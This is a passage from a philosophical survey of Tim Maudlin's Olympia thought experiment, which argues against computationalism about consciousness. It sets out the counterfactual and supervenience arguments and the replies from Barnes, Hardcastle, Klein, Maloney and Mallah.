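| 1 | 4 | 2 | the twos float falls and starts the second copy |
| 6 | 4 | 7 | the ones float falls and starts the first copy |
| 7 | 4 | 8 | the fours float rises and starts the third copy, which carries into an eights trough |

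To show that Olympia runs π, Maudlin must also define its states. Olympia is in a given state of π if a running copy of Klara is in that state, or if the armature is passing over a trough at which Klara would have been in that state. This definition groups very different physical conditions together, much as Putnam did when he sorted the rock's states into "odd" and "even". But Putnam's grouping matched only one trace, while Olympia would go through the right states and make the right changes whatever was on the tape. In Maudlin's view, to be programmed with π is to have exactly these dispositions, so Olympia is running π even while the armature is the only large part in motion.

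When the tape holds 3, the copies of Klara don't move, but their presence determines whether the machine is adding one or just writing 4 whatever the input.

### The contradiction

Let π be a program for a toothache and τ its tape, and suppose Olympia is built for that run. With everything connected, Olympia runs π on τ, so by the sufficiency condition it has a toothache. If we disconnect the copies of Klara and run Olympia again, the armature computes only a constant function, so by the necessity condition there is no toothache. But in both runs the armature travels the same path, empties and fills the same troughs and releases the same latches. The physical activity is the same, so by the supervenience thesis Olympia has a toothache in both runs or in neither.

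Klein states the difficulty in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*: "Consciousness supervenes on activity; computation supervenes on structure." Choosing a different program would not avoid this difficulty, because Maudlin's method works for any program and any finite run of it.

A computationalist can't give up the sufficiency condition, since that is the theory. They could consistently give up the necessity condition, holding that the right program is enough for a toothache but that some toothaches involve no interesting computation. But then the armature alone must have the toothache. Since we can build an armature for any run of any program, a hose and a row of troughs could have any experience that a program can produce, and the computation would explain none of these experiences. Maudlin thinks this would gut the theory, and it is hard to disagree.

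That leaves the supervenience thesis. A computationalist might reject it, or accept it but deny that the activity is the same in the two runs.

### Pins the ball never reaches

Maudlin uses an example he owes to Kevin Kelly to rebut the quickest way of denying that the activity is the same, which is to count a difference in what would have happened as a difference in the physical process. In a deterministic pinball machine, a ball that starts from the same place at the same speed always takes the same path. If we remove a few pins that the ball never comes near, it takes the same path as before, and a physicist would explain that path in the same way. But some counterfactuals have changed, because a ball given a different initial push would have entered the region where the pins were, and its path there would now be different. The counterfactuals can change while the actual process stays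 the same because they depend on the whole layout of the board and the process involves only part of it.

He also points out that we can't simply define "the same physical activity" to include the counterfactuals. If we could, even a Cartesian dualist, who thinks the mind is a non-physical substance, could accept the supervenience thesis by counting any difference in the soul as a difference in physical activity.

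The pinball example shows that a machine's actual process can stay the same while what it would have done in other circumstances changes. It doesn't show which of the two an experience such as a toothache depends on, because a pinball machine has no experiences. Maudlin still needs the supervenience thesis to establish that.

Olympia's floats aren't quite like the pins that the ball never touches in the pinball machine, because when the armature releases a latch over a full trough, the water holds the float up. Maudlin allows for this when he writes that the toothache would have to depend on the armature "and perhaps the floats". Removing the floats along with the copies would slightly change what happens during the run. Maudlin's next two cases avoid this problem by leaving the floats in place.

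### A block that touches nothing

Removing clockwork the size of the solar system may also make people suspect that something physical must have changed. In what Maudlin calls the *argument by addition*, someone instead leaves the clockwork in place and hangs a thin piece of metal between the gear teeth of each copy of Klara, without letting it touch any part of the machine.

When Olympia runs on τ, no chain pulls and no gear turns, so nothing touches this second block. If the tape had been different, a float would have moved and its chain would have pulled out the wooden block, but the gears would then have jammed against the metal one. The armature would have carried on, because the return chain stops it only when a copy starts running. In the adding machine, a starting number of 1 would again have led to 4. With the second blocks in place, Olympia therefore computes a constant function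 again. A computationalist has to say that adding the metal blocks ended the toothache, even though they exerted no force on anything.

The idle clamp on a working brain raises the same difficulty, but someone might reply that the clamp, unlike the second block, is always measuring something, namely the neurons' voltages.

Maudlin's example also avoids a doubt about cutting the veto gate out of the three-gate circuit, which is that even a wire at 0 may count as carrying a signal. Olympia's chains lie slack, and Maudlin allows that their links may not even touch, so the second block changes no signal, not even one comparable to a low voltage.

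### A chain that rusts

The *argument by subtraction* uses the chains. Suppose we run Olympia on τ repeatedly while the chains slowly rust. At first they are strong enough to pull out the blocks, so Olympia is running π and has a toothache every time. Eventually they become so weak that they would snap if a float pulled on them. From then on, no copy of Klara could start, and Olympia is no longer running π. Nothing noticeable happens when the chains pass this point, since no float ever pulls on them. Yet the computationalist must say that Olympia has a toothache on an earlier run but not on a later one, even though every part moved in the same way on both.

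This case has an advantage over the second block, because nobody interferes with the machine between the two runs. But it also makes a possible computationalist reply clearer. A chain's strength is a physical property that it has even when nothing pulls on it, so the machine's condition differs between the two runs although the same things happen in both. Someone who thinks that experience depends on a system's present condition as well as its activity can consistently say that the rust makes a difference.

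Saying this means rejecting the supervenience thesis, the other response Maudlin considers. He objects that rejecting it doesn't explain how an isolated piece of metal, or the strength of an unused chain, could have such an effect. He also argues that it puts computationalists at odds with brain researchers, who look for the basis of experience in what neurons are doing. His example is a severed synapse that had played no part in the recorded activity.

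He adds a further charge, which I find less convincing in the form he gives it.

 

Computationalists often ask us to imagine a surgeon who replaces someone's neurons one at a time with silicon parts. Most people conclude that the mind would survive, because it is hard to see how the material carrying the signals could matter. Maudlin thinks this conclusion rests on the same intuition as the supervenience thesis. If an untouched piece of metal can end an experience, he asks, who knows what might follow from replacing nerve fibres with copper wires? But in the version he quotes from the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, each chip has the same input-output function as the neuron it replaces, so the silicon brain keeps the counterfactual structure that the jammed Olympia has lost. A computationalist can therefore apply the same standard to both and accept that the silicon brain has experiences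 while denying that the jammed Olympia does.

### How far the conclusion reaches

Maudlin concludes that running a particular program can't be sufficient for any form of mentality. John Searle had tried to prove much the same thing with his Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules for shuffling symbols. Maudlin thinks Searle's argument fails, because any understanding the shuffling produced could belong to a second mind, separate from the man's. This objection doesn't apply to Olympia, which has no man inside it.

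The phrase "any form of mentality" covers more than consciousness, and the argument is weaker for those other forms. Maudlin imagines an Olympia that solves a problem. It does so intelligently when the second blocks are out of the way and stupidly when they are a few centimetres over, even though it does exactly the same things in both cases. He means this to sound absurd, but he grants that intelligence seems to depend on dispositions in a way that an itch does not. It is not so strange to think that a solution counts as intelligent partly because of what the solver would have done with a different problem.

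Maudlin's argument also leaves open that a silicon or hydraulic copy of a brain may be conscious. He describes increasingly abstract ways to make such a copy. The first replaces the neurons with silicon and keeps the pattern of electrical signals. The next replaces the electricity with pulses of water in pipes and keeps only the pattern of causes and effects. The last doesn't require anything to pass from one part to another, only that one part would have been different if the other had been. Olympia's chains meet this last requirement. An intact chain carries information about the water in its trough because it would have pulled if the level had been wrong, while a rusted chain carries none, although both hang equally still. Olympia therefore counts only against theories that require no more than this for consciousness.

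Maudlin does not dismiss counterfactuals either. He writes near the end of his paper that nothing in his arguments makes dispositions irrelevant to consciousness, and that computational structure may still be necessary for it. If it is, he adds, the physical activity itself must directly support the counterfactual relations. This is compatible with the supervenience thesis, because two systems with the same activity would then also share whichever counterfactuals matter. *The Many Computations Interpretation (MCI) of Quantum Mechanics* (2007) instead reads him as concluding that only actual activity matters, which is an easy conclusion to draw from the supervenience thesis.

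Olympia fails this further test because the armature carries out the run while the copies of Klara hold the alternatives. Maudlin compares Olympia to a film, in which each stopped copy of Klara is like a single frame and the armature passes along the row like a projector's light, giving an illusion of Klara in action. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* similarly counts an alternative only if the part that carries it is also helping to produce the current state. However, the paper mistakenly describes the armature as the idle part of Olympia, when the armature moves and the copies of Klara are idle.

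Maudlin supports the insensitivity claim for idle machinery. If a part does nothing during an experience, jamming or removing it leaves the experience unchanged. But he assumes this when he adopts the supervenience thesis, and uses Olympia to show that a computationalist can't assume it too. The second block and the rusting chains show readers who already doubt the thesis what that doubt commits them to, but don't prove that the doubt is mistaken.

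Maudlin also doesn't hold that any matching trace is enough. By his definition of its states, Olympia goes through the same states of π as Klara and leaves the same water in the troughs. But a vast number of gears turn in Klara, while in Olympia an arm moves along a row. The supervenience thesis applies to systems with the same physical activity, so it doesn't imply that these two have the same experience. His demand for active causal connections suggests that they don't. On that view, Olympia probably never had a toothache, with or without the copies. Klara might well have had one, and would still have had it if someone had jammed only the gears that weren't going to turn.

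## Answers to Olympia: causes, dispositions and what counts as running a program

Maudlin reaches his contradiction by granting that the complete Olympia runs π even while a hose on a moving arm carries out all the activity. He can grant this because he judges whether a machine runs a program by what it would do with other tapes. Most of his critics reject that standard and keep the supervenience thesis. Others keep the standard and accept that whether a machine has a toothache can depend on something outside its activity.

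### When the tape does nothing

Maudlin asks little of a machine that runs a program. It needs enough distinguishable states and enough structure to make the right conditionals true, and it must be capable of reacting to its tape. Barnes, in *The Causal History of Computational Activity* (1991), requires that the input actually play a part, as an active cause of the computing. His argument against Olympia comes to this:

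1. A machine computes on an input only if the input is an active cause of what the machine then does.
2. When Olympia runs on τ, the water in the troughs is not an active cause of the armature's movements.
3. So Olympia is not computing on τ, whether or not the copies of Klara are in working order.

In the adding machine, Klara opens the drain of the ones trough because the water stopped its float. Olympia's armature opens the same drain because it hits a rod, and it would hit the rod even if the trough were empty.

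The sufficiency condition implies a toothache only for machines that run π on τ, so on Barnes's view it gives no reason to think Olympia ever had one. Neither the second block nor the rust then removes a toothache, so the supervenience thesis survives. The computational theory also survives, since Klara may still have the toothache.

The fours trough is empty at the start, and Klara fills it because it is empty. If only a push counted as an active cause, Klara would no longer count as computing when it reached an empty trough, because an absence of water doesn't push anything. A looser requirement would be that the machine's next action must come about through its reading of the trough. Klara meets this requirement because its float drops to the bottom, and the length of the drop determines which gears engage. Olympia doesn't, because its floats have no part in moving the armature, whether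 the troughs are full or empty.

A builder could also satisfy the condition too easily. Suppose the water that drains from each trough falls on a paddle wheel, which pushes the armature to the next trough. With 3 on the tape, the ones and twos troughs are full, so the tape now drives the run. But the rods and barriers still fix what the armature does at each trough, and the copies of Klara still handle the alternatives. If someone jams the copies, this Olympia no longer adds, although everything moves as before. The second block is then a problem again. To exclude such a machine, the condition would have to require that each symbol cause the particular step that π assigns to it.

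Even the stronger condition doesn't settle whether Klara's toothache would continue if we blocked gears that don't turn during the run. These gears would turn only for symbols that never come up on τ. Blocking them changes the program, but the tape still drives every step that occurs, so Barnes's condition holds before and after. A computationalist can say that the toothache continues. As Standish notes, computationalism assigns the same experience to programs that match on every input, but leaves open whether programs that differ on some inputs have the same experience when they go through the same states.

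### Multiplying by zero

Hardcastle thinks Maudlin confuses an algorithm, which covers inputs a machine may never receive, with the particular computation that takes place. Her example is a water machine that multiplies. The water level in each tank stands for a whole number, and an empty tank stands for 0. If every pair of numbers the machine ever receives includes a 0, it only has to knock out stoppers and let the tanks drain, so it looks like a machine that gives 0 whatever the input. The floats and extra tanks that would let it multiply 2 by 3 never move.

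Hardcastle argues that Maudlin's reasoning must be faulty because it would also rule out a computational theory of multiplication, which she finds absurd. By that reasoning, the machine multiplies when the extra tanks are connected and doesn't when they are disconnected, although its activity is the same. She argues that multiplying 0 by 5 depends only on what physically happens at the time, while running a multiplication program also depends on what the machine would do with other numbers. Likewise, she holds that having a particular experience depends on the activity at that time, while being a conscious system also requires being able to have other experiences when given other inputs.

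On this view, the second block and the rusting chain affect whether Olympia is a conscious system, but they don't affect the toothache. This is much less strange than an untouched piece of metal affecting the toothache itself. But the view also implies that the armature alone has the toothache, and Hardcastle accepts this. She adds that if the wind blew the leaves in her backyard into an arrangement that mimicked her brain state on waking, the leaves would briefly have an experience.

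Maudlin already distinguishes a system's capacity for consciousness from the exercise of that capacity, and his sufficiency condition is about the exercise. The multiplication example doesn't refute him either, because he assumes that toothaches depend only on present activity but doesn't assume the same about multiplication. We can reasonably say that a device counts as multiplying 0 by 5 partly because it would have turned 2 and 3 into 6. If so, the absurdity comes from extending the supervenience thesis to multiplication, which Maudlin can decline to do.

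Hardcastle's account of experience is more problematic. She first identifies having an experience with producing the appropriate input-output pair, and then with having the appropriate neurons fire in the correct order. These are not equivalent, since a lookup table could produce the pair without any neurons. She also grants that one pair is consistent with any number of algorithms. A machine that gives 0 for the numbers 0 and 5 might be multiplying them or picking the smaller one. If the pair is enough for the experience, the algorithm doesn't help explain why the machine has a toothache rather than an itch, which leaves little of the computational theory she set out to defend.

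### Dispositions that parts keep

Klein also wants computation to depend on what happens at the time, but he wants it to depend on how the machine works too. In his 2008 paper, he proposes that the activity of computing depends entirely on changes in the intrinsic properties of the material that carries it out, meaning the properties it has regardless of its surroundings. Klein calls this a dispositional theory of implementation. A *disposition* is a property of a part because of which it responds in a certain way when triggered.

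Dispositions aren't the same as facts about what would happen. A glass vase is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces its fragility to the irregular atomic structure of the glass. If we pack the vase in thick foam, it would no longer break if someone dropped it. But the glass hasn't changed, so the vase is still fragile.

*Antidotes for Dispositional Essentialism* (Schrenk, 2010) distinguishes two kinds of such cases, finks and antidotes. A *fink* destroys the object's internal structure when the trigger comes, so that the object loses the disposition before it can respond. An *antidote* leaves the disposition intact but interrupts the events that lead from the trigger to the response, as a medicine can stop a swallowed poison from killing someone.

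In the three-gate circuit, the output gate has a disposition to give 0 when g1 is 1. Suppose that on the run with a = 1 and b = 0, somebody has glued the switch for b. Pushing the switch would have made the output drop to 0 before, but now it would have no effect. A counterfactual about the whole circuit has changed, but the output gate hasn't. If we took the gate out and put a 1 on both of its input wires, it would still give 0. In the no-veto circuit, the engineer rewired the gate itself, so the same test would give 1.

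With this distinction, we can set out the dispositional reply as an argument:

1. A system is running a computation while its parts exercise the dispositions that the computation calls for.
2. Idle parts exercise no dispositions.
3. So whether a system is running a computation does not depend on its idle parts.

If this is right, computation depends on activity just as Maudlin thinks experience does, and a computationalist can accept the supervenience thesis. Klein concludes that a system can run a program on some inputs but not on others. The circuit with the glued switch runs the original program on two of the four inputs. Chalmers's stricter standard covers every combination of values, so a system that can't make some of the required transitions doesn't implement the program at all.

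The second block works like an antidote. It would stop the copies of Klara from running, but it leaves every gear, chain and float as it was. The rusting chain is different because it has lost a disposition of its own, the ability to pass on a pull without breaking. If experience depended on every disposition of every part, the rust could therefore end the toothache, but the block could not. Klein's theory treats the two cases alike because it counts only exercised dispositions, and no float ever pulls the chain.

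The same reasoning applies to the idle voltage clamp. While it injects no current, the neurons still trigger one another, so the computation continues and the computationalist doesn't have to say that an idle device ended an experience.

But the theory also has to deal with Maudlin's other target, Zuboff's scattered brain, so it must require that the response of one part set off the response of the next. A neuron in a separate bath still exercises a disposition when its cartridge stimulates it to fire, and it goes through the same internal changes as before. If computing consisted only of such changes within each neuron, scattering the neurons would preserve the computation.

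Deciding what counts as one disposition is harder. Standish imagines two programs, one that applies AND to a pair of registers and one that applies OR. When both registers hold 1, both programs give 1. If a gate's disposition is its whole rule, the AND gate and the OR gate are exercising different dispositions, and rules for inputs that never arrive matter. If a disposition is a single response to a single input, the two gates are exercising the same one, and the unused rules don't matter. But a frozen gate, stuck at 1, also gives 1 when its inputs are both 1. It differs from the other two only in that its inputs don't cause its output. So the dispositional reply works best if a disposition is a single response caused by its input.

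This also helps with the armature, which might otherwise seem to run π on the one tape for which it gets everything right. The rods are disposed to open plugs when something hits them, and the hose is disposed to fill whatever is open beneath it. But π requires responses that depend on whether a trough is full or empty, and neither disposition provides them. On this reading, the dispositional reply implies, as Barnes holds, that Olympia isn't running π in either of Maudlin's runs. A more permissive reading, on which the right results on τ are enough, would imply that the armature alone has the toothache.

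### A machine that is handed its answers

Klein returned to the subject in *Olympia and Other O-Machines* (2015), arguing that machines that merely reproduce a pre-programmed series of changes belong with oracle machines, or O-machines, even if they would have behaved like Turing machines on other inputs. An O-machine, which Alan Turing described in the 1930s, has an added "oracle" that supplies the answers to certain questions in a single step, by unspecified means. Olympia's oracle is its rods and barriers, which store the results of Klara's run for the armature to go through one by one. Similarly, a pupil who copies the answer 4 from a card isn't adding, even if a tutor is standing by to do the sum if the question isn't 3 + 1.

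Mathematicians use oracle machines to study problems that no Turing machine can solve. Olympia cannot solve such problems because, as Standish points out, its oracle contains only the output of an ordinary computation. Klein's classification depends instead on the machine's architecture. He takes an architecture's basic operations to be the most basic places at which one can intervene on it.

The adding machine illustrates how this could separate Klara from Olympia. Klara follows the same rule at the ones trough and the twos trough: empty a full trough and move on. If an engineer changes that rule, Klara's behavior changes at both troughs. Olympia has a separate rod for each trough. Removing one rod changes one step, and no single part can be altered to change both steps in the way that changing Klara's rule does.

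Klein grants that Olympia computes but argues that claims about Olympia don't threaten arguments about Turing machines. If he is right, the second block and the rusting chain are a problem only for someone who thinks machines of Olympia's kind could have toothaches. But Maudlin's sufficiency condition covers any machine programmed with π, so a computationalist who uses this reply has to restrict the condition to machines that run π by the right sort of operations.

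One reason for the restriction is that, as Campero and colleagues point out, consciousness might well depend on the method a system uses as well as the result. Bubble sort and merge sort, for example, put a list in the same order by different methods. Someone can hold this and still be a computational functionalist. Maudlin also thinks functionalists were right to require behaviour to have causes of the right form. In his view, computationalists lose this insight when they let the stopped copies of Klara make a difference, because the copies have no causal role in what Olympia does. A computationalist who adopts Barnes's condition or Klein's restriction therefore moves a long way towards the view Maudlin prefers.

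Klein (2019), in *Computation, consciousness, and "Computation and consciousness"*, points out that Maudlin presupposes that suitable counterfactual requirements keep rocks from computing, so his argument doesn't need the claim that everything computes, which Putnam's rock was meant to show. A computationalist who answers Putnam with such requirements, as Chalmers does, therefore hasn't yet answered Maudlin, because the requirements themselves create the problem Maudlin raises. Klein also observes that Maudlin reads computationalism narrowly, as the claim that some Turing machine can be conscious. The wider thesis is that being the right kind of computer is enough for consciousness, whatever kind that turns out to be.

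It isn't clear how much the wider thesis gains from this. Maudlin takes the Turing machine to be the most general case, and adds that one could easily state similar conditions for finite-state machines. Turing machines are general in that they can compute any function other standard computers can. But two machines can compute the same function in different ways, as the sorting example shows, so this generality doesn't guarantee that a result about Turing machines holds for every computer.

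But one can build something like Olympia without a tape. We could freeze the three-gate circuit at the values of its actual run and add a sensor that switches in a working copy of the original if an input changes. With the sensor connected, the combined circuit gives the correct output for all four inputs. With the sensor's wire cut, it does so for only two, though the actual run is unchanged. The same could be done to a network in which many parts work at once. So computationalists can't avoid the problem just by giving up Turing machines. They also need a reason, such as the one Klein offered in 2015, to treat a replay with a working copy on standby as a different kind of computer from the original.

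### Letting the block matter

In *Re: Implementation*, a mailing-list post, Maloney (1999) rejects the supervenience thesis. He argues that which program a system runs depends on the whole system, including parts that do not interact with the others on a particular run. If experience depends on the program, two systems with the same activity can have different experiences. Maloney thinks the thesis is probably true of human brains but false of Olympia, because Maudlin designed Olympia so that its program would depend on parts that never move.

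This position is compatible with materialism. Maudlin mentions a principle weaker than the supervenience thesis, that physically identical brains have the same experiences. Computationalists need something like it, because a system's computational structure depends on its physical structure. Maloney can accept the weaker principle, because an Olympia with sound chains differs physically from one with rusted chains.

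Maudlin's case for the stronger thesis starts from the fact that experiences happen at particular times. But an event can happen at a particular time and still have features that depend on what didn't happen. A lottery draw may take place at 12:05, yet its fairness depends on whether the other balls could have come out.

Maudlin could reply that nobody feels the fairness of a draw, whereas a pain exists only in being felt. That is a good reason to think pain is unlike fairness, but it won't persuade someone who already believes that feeling a pain consists in running a program. On that view, what the system would have done in other circumstances is part of what it is to feel the pain, so using the supervenience thesis against them assumes what is in dispute.

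Anyone who rejects it must accept that an untouched block can remove a toothache. Another contributor to the *Re: Implementation* exchange found this sort of reply "rather magical", because the inert block's only role on this run is to account for what the machine would have done. Klein mentions that xenon, which is chemically inert, can also remove consciousness, but xenon has to reach the brain to do it.

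A defender could reply that the block doesn't have to act on anything. A woman becomes a widow the moment her husband dies, however far away he is. In the same way, the block might change whether the armature's movement counts as running π without changing the movement. The comparison shows that a fact about one thing can change because of something that never touches it. But a woman can be a widow without knowing it, and it is much harder to believe that someone's toothache could stop without making any difference to them. If π made Olympia print complaints about a tooth, it would print the same complaints on the same run with the metal blocks in place, so whether Olympia was in pain would make no difference to anything it did.

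Someone who takes this position also has to say what belongs to the system. The rusting chain is one of Olympia's own parts, while the second block is a separate object that would be harmless a few centimetres to one side. If the block matters because it would jam the gears, then a mechanic who has decided to jam them if they ever start to turn should matter too, and Olympia's toothache would depend on the mechanic's resolve. To avoid this, one could hold that experience depends on a system's activity and the present condition of its own parts, but not on objects around it. The rust could then end the toothache, but the block couldn't. This view is consistent, but it is hard to see why the rust and the block should differ when both leave the copies of Klara unable to take over.

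One could deny that the copies are inert by appealing to the multiverse that Standish discusses. Some of its branches contain an Olympia with a different tape, whose copies of Klara do start running. Even if the program takes no inputs, noise and errors will put the machine into other states in some branches. The second block would then jam gears in those branches, but not in the branch where we asked about the toothache. This proposal makes a toothache depend on gears in another branch, which is no easier to understand than a toothache that depends on a block that touches nothing.

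Maloney ends by arguing that if consciousness is computational, and physical processes can carry out computations, then physical processes can be conscious. Maudlin could accept the inference and deny that consciousness is computational.

Maloney's complaint about how Maudlin built Olympia is stronger. The order of the troughs and the placing of the rods encode a record of one run. Maudlin rules out a rock that "changes state" merely because time passes, but Maloney thinks Olympia relies on the same sort of trick. He suggests one could build a computer around such a rock that would take over if the inputs were different. By a standard like Maudlin's, the rock and its computer would be running the program even while the rock sat there. This gives a computationalist a reason to reject Maudlin's standard for running a program, as Barnes does, without giving up the supervenience thesis.

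### Which replies leave the toothache alone

The replies reject different assumptions of Maudlin's and imply different things about the toothache. In the table, the dispositional reply includes the requirement that inputs cause the responses.

| Reply | Armature alone | Complete Olympia | Olympia with metal blocks or weak chains | Assumption rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The input must be an active cause | no toothache from running π | no toothache from running π | no toothache from running π | Olympia runs π on τ |
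| The actual computation is enough | toothache | toothache | toothache | a toothache needs a nontrivial computation |
| Running a program means exercising dispositions | no toothache from running π | no toothache from running π | no toothache from running π | running π requires the right response to every tape |
| Olympia is an oracle machine | left open | left open | left open | the sufficiency condition covers every machine that runs π |
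| The whole system matters | no toothache | toothache | no toothache | the supervenience thesis |

Klein's dispositional account best supports the insensitivity claim, because it explains why idle parts make no difference to the computation. If someone jams gears in Klara that weren't going to turn, the parts that do move still exercise the same dispositions, and the toothache continues. The account does not support the claim for changes that stop the working parts from triggering one another, such as freezing a circuit or scattering a brain. Hardcastle's reply also supports the claim, but extends it to the armature and the leaves. Barnes's condition is compatible with the claim but does not imply it.

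Maloney's reply conflicts with the claim wherever a change to idle parts takes away the program that an experience needs. This doesn't mean that every such change matters. Maloney says programs range continuously from those that can handle any input to those that break on all inputs but one. He thinks it is meaningless to ask which of them are conscious, and adds that whoever is having the experience wouldn't be sensitive to whether the machine breaks. That remark is hard to reconcile with the view that the second block ends Olympia's toothache. Setting that remark aside, someone who rejects the supervenience thesis could say that the toothache survives the loss of the bell instruction but not the loss of every alternative. They would then have to explain how much a program can lose before the toothache stops.

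## The derailable computer: a different computation that may give the same experience

If a toothache can survive the loss of one unused instruction but not the loss of every alternative, a computationalist has to say what the machine loses in the second case but not in the first. The physicist Jacques Mallah suggests an answer in *The Many Computations Interpretation (MCI) of Quantum Mechanics*. He considers a computer that works normally on its actual input but would derail on any other, because someone has disconnected the machinery it would then need. The computer no longer runs its original program, but Mallah thinks the program it still runs may be enough for the experience.

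His argument has four steps:

1. A system implements a computation only if it would follow the rules from every state that the description covers, including states it never enters.
2. The disconnected computer would break the original rules on other inputs, so it doesn't implement the original computation.
3. Its working parts still determine one another's states in a lawful way, so it implements some other computation, which is related to the original.
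4. This related computation may be sufficient for consciousness.

In the first two steps, Mallah grants Maudlin's claim that computation depends on unused parts. Mallah denies only that a machine must lose its experience when it loses its original computation. Maudlin's sufficiency condition is consistent with this, because it allows more than one program to give a toothache.

The fourth step is tentative. It is also weaker than the insensitivity claim, because a machine could stay conscious while its toothache turned into an itch. Mallah goes further in a later paper, *Structure and Dynamics in Implementation of Computations*, and suggests that two computations may be so closely related that they would give the same consciousness from a particular starting state.

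### Why the variables need an arrangement

The third step would be trivial if every object implemented something related to the original computation, so Mallah needs a definition that rules out objects such as rocks. He defines computations using a *combinatorial structured state automaton*. Like the automaton Chalmers prefers, it has separate variables and rules for how each one changes. Mallah also specifies how the variables are arranged, for instance in a row or on a grid. A particular computation consists of an automaton, a starting state and a number of steps.

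One of Mallah's examples shows why the arrangement matters. Suppose exactly one lamp in a row of eight is lit, and the light moves one place along at each step. We could number the places in binary from 000 to 111, in any order, and read the three digits of the lit place as three separate variables. By choosing the order, we could make these variables go through whatever sequence we wanted. Mallah points out that a long enough row would seem to run any computation.

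He rules this out because all three variables come from a single fact, the light's position along the row. If the lamps instead formed a chessboard with one lit square, the lit square's row and column would count as two variables, because rearranging the columns wouldn't change which row the light was in.

A second example shows that giving each variable its own place isn't enough. Eight weights, each twice as heavy as the last, stand for the digits of a binary number. The pointer of a weighing scale shows which weights are on it, so we could label each pointer position "prime" or "not prime" and claim that the scale tests numbers for primality. We could even let a missing weight stand for 1 in some places and 0 in others, so that the empty scale represents 17 and its pointer position is labelled "prime". Mallah therefore requires that the physical quantity standing for a result should not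 reveal the earlier values that produced it, except where the result itself reveals them. The scale fails this requirement because its pointer reveals every digit of the number, while the output of a real prime tester would reveal only whether the number is prime.

### Switches that match by accident

Mallah also denies that matching activity is enough. He imagines a cellular automaton, a grid of cells in which each cell's next state depends on its neighbours. It is built from a heap of electronic switches joined by tangled wires, with many extra wires that carry unrelated signals. We could learn little about the grid by watching the switches, but we could work out each cell's neighbours and reconstruct the automaton by tracing which switches affect which.

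Suppose the switches in another heap flip at random and happen to match the first heap exactly for a while. Mallah thinks these switches surely don't implement the automaton, because the automaton's grid has nothing to do with how the switches are arranged. He therefore rejects what he calls the *activity hypothesis*, that consciousness depends only on actual physical activity and not on what the laws of physics imply about other states.

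The random switches are a good counterexample to the trace thesis, which implies that both heaps have the same experience. They are less of a problem for Maudlin. Signals travel along the wires and flip the switches in the first heap but not in the second, so the heaps differ in physical activity. Mallah anticipates this reply and grants that we could reconstruct the grid from the activity in the wires, but says this would work only because we would be tracing causes. Even so, these causes operate during the run, so the comparison doesn't show that a wire matters if it stays idle throughout.

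The weaker conclusion is enough for the derailable computer, because its working parts still have causal connections to one another. A system that replays a film of the activity lacks those connections. Mallah says that such a system doesn't check at each step whether it has derailed, so it implements no interesting computation and can't be conscious.

### What the altered circuit computes

In the three-gate circuit, the engineer's no-veto version sends g2 straight to the output and ignores g1. We can write out the computation it implements and compare it with the original, row by row:

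| Part | Original rule | No-veto rule | Rows that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| g1 | a AND b | a AND b | 4 of 4 |
| g2 | a OR b | a OR b | 4 of 4 |
| output | g2 AND NOT g1 | g2 | 3 of 4 |

The original circuit tests whether exactly one input is 1, and the altered circuit tests whether at least one is. Their rules differ only in the row where g1 and g2 are both 1, which the run with a = 1 and b = 0 never reaches. On that run, a still sets g2 and g2 still sets the output.

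The later paper suggests a second way to compare the circuits. Mallah says we can sometimes leave an inactive part out of the computation and treat what it would have sent as an input. If we leave out g1 and treat its wire as an input that stays at 0, both circuits follow the same two rules: g2 is a OR b, and the output is g2. So both circuits carry out the same smaller computation on this run. If that computation were sufficient for some experience, both would have that experience.

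This description is legitimate because a physical system implements many computations at once, and on a computational theory it has an experience if any one of them is sufficient for it. Mallah uses the same method for a computer in a "straightjacket", a monitor that would force the computer back onto a recorded sequence if it strayed. The monitor never intervenes, so we can leave it out of the description and treat its lack of corrections as a fixed input. The computer then carries out the same run as it would without the monitor. A computationalist could treat the idle voltage clamp in the same way.

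But the method needs a limit on which parts we can leave out. If we could leave out any part and treat its signals as inputs, we could leave out all three gates. The frozen circuit would then match the original, because no rules would be left on which they could differ.

### Which computations are close enough?

Anyone who uses this defence has to attach the toothache to a class of computations instead of a single one. There is a good reason to do so, because no physical computer follows its program under all conditions. A bullet would stop it, for example, and Mallah notes that descriptions of computers usually leave such conditions out. People are derailable too. Someone with a toothache might faint if a bell rang, but it would be odd to conclude that they don't have the same toothache as someone who wouldn't faint.

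The defence also works well against Maudlin's objection about the severed synapse. If experience attaches to a class of computations, computationalists can agree with brain researchers that cutting an unused connection changed nothing, because the neurons that fired still affected one another as before.

But Mallah gives examples of the class without saying what puts a computation in it. A computer with a fuse that blows on certain inputs is a good candidate, because it computes normally until it halts. He excludes a case in which some switches hold an input and others hold a default output, which happens to be the correct answer for that input. If the input were different, a man called Bob might come by, read it and set the right output, but in the actual run he never comes. Mallah calls this a trivial computation, since any switches anywhere could stand for the output, and says it can't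 be closely related to the real one in the sense of "having the same consciousness if any".

The verdict on Bob seems right, but that phrase makes the defence circular. We wanted to know whether the derailable computer has the same experience as the original, and the answer was that it does if their computations are closely related. So "closely related" can't mean that the computations give the same experience.

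Counting the rows on which the rules agree would avoid the circularity, but it gives poor results. The no-veto circuit agrees with the original on 11 of its 12 rows. The frozen circuit still agrees on 7, even though none of its gates responds to its inputs, because a gate stuck at one value matches the original on every row where the original gate gives that value. We could also turn the original into the frozen circuit by changing five rows, one at a time. If such a small change always preserved the experience exactly, the frozen circuit would have the same experience as the original.

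Mallah could reply that the experience shrinks along the way. In *The partial brain thought experiment*, he imagines removing a brain piece by piece while supplying what remains with exactly the signals that the missing parts would have sent. The remaining parts work as before, but eventually there are too few of them to support thought. He argues that the experience becomes more and more partial, rather than staying the same or suddenly vanishing. If an intact brain adds 23 and 45 to get 68, the partial brain may only work out that 2_ plus 4_ is 6_, without noticing that anything is missing. He says that for a computationalist, replacing parts with dummies that go through a fixed sequence has the same effect as removing them.

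This makes a gradual loss plausible, but it is hard to reconcile with his treatment of the monitor. In both cases we leave out a part and supply its signals from outside, yet Mallah concludes that the experience is presumably unchanged without the monitor but partly lost without the brain tissue. He can say that the tissue was contributing and the monitor was idle. But this doesn't settle a case like g1, where he, like a defender of the link thesis, would have to decide whether silence counts as a contribution.

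A computationalist could borrow from Klein's account of dispositions and define the class as every computation in which, on the actual run, the same parts give the same responses to the same causes. This definition excludes the frozen circuit without mentioning experience. But it allows any rules for inputs that never arrive, so the defence would become the link thesis, and referring to related computations would add nothing to it.

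### What is left for Olympia's armature

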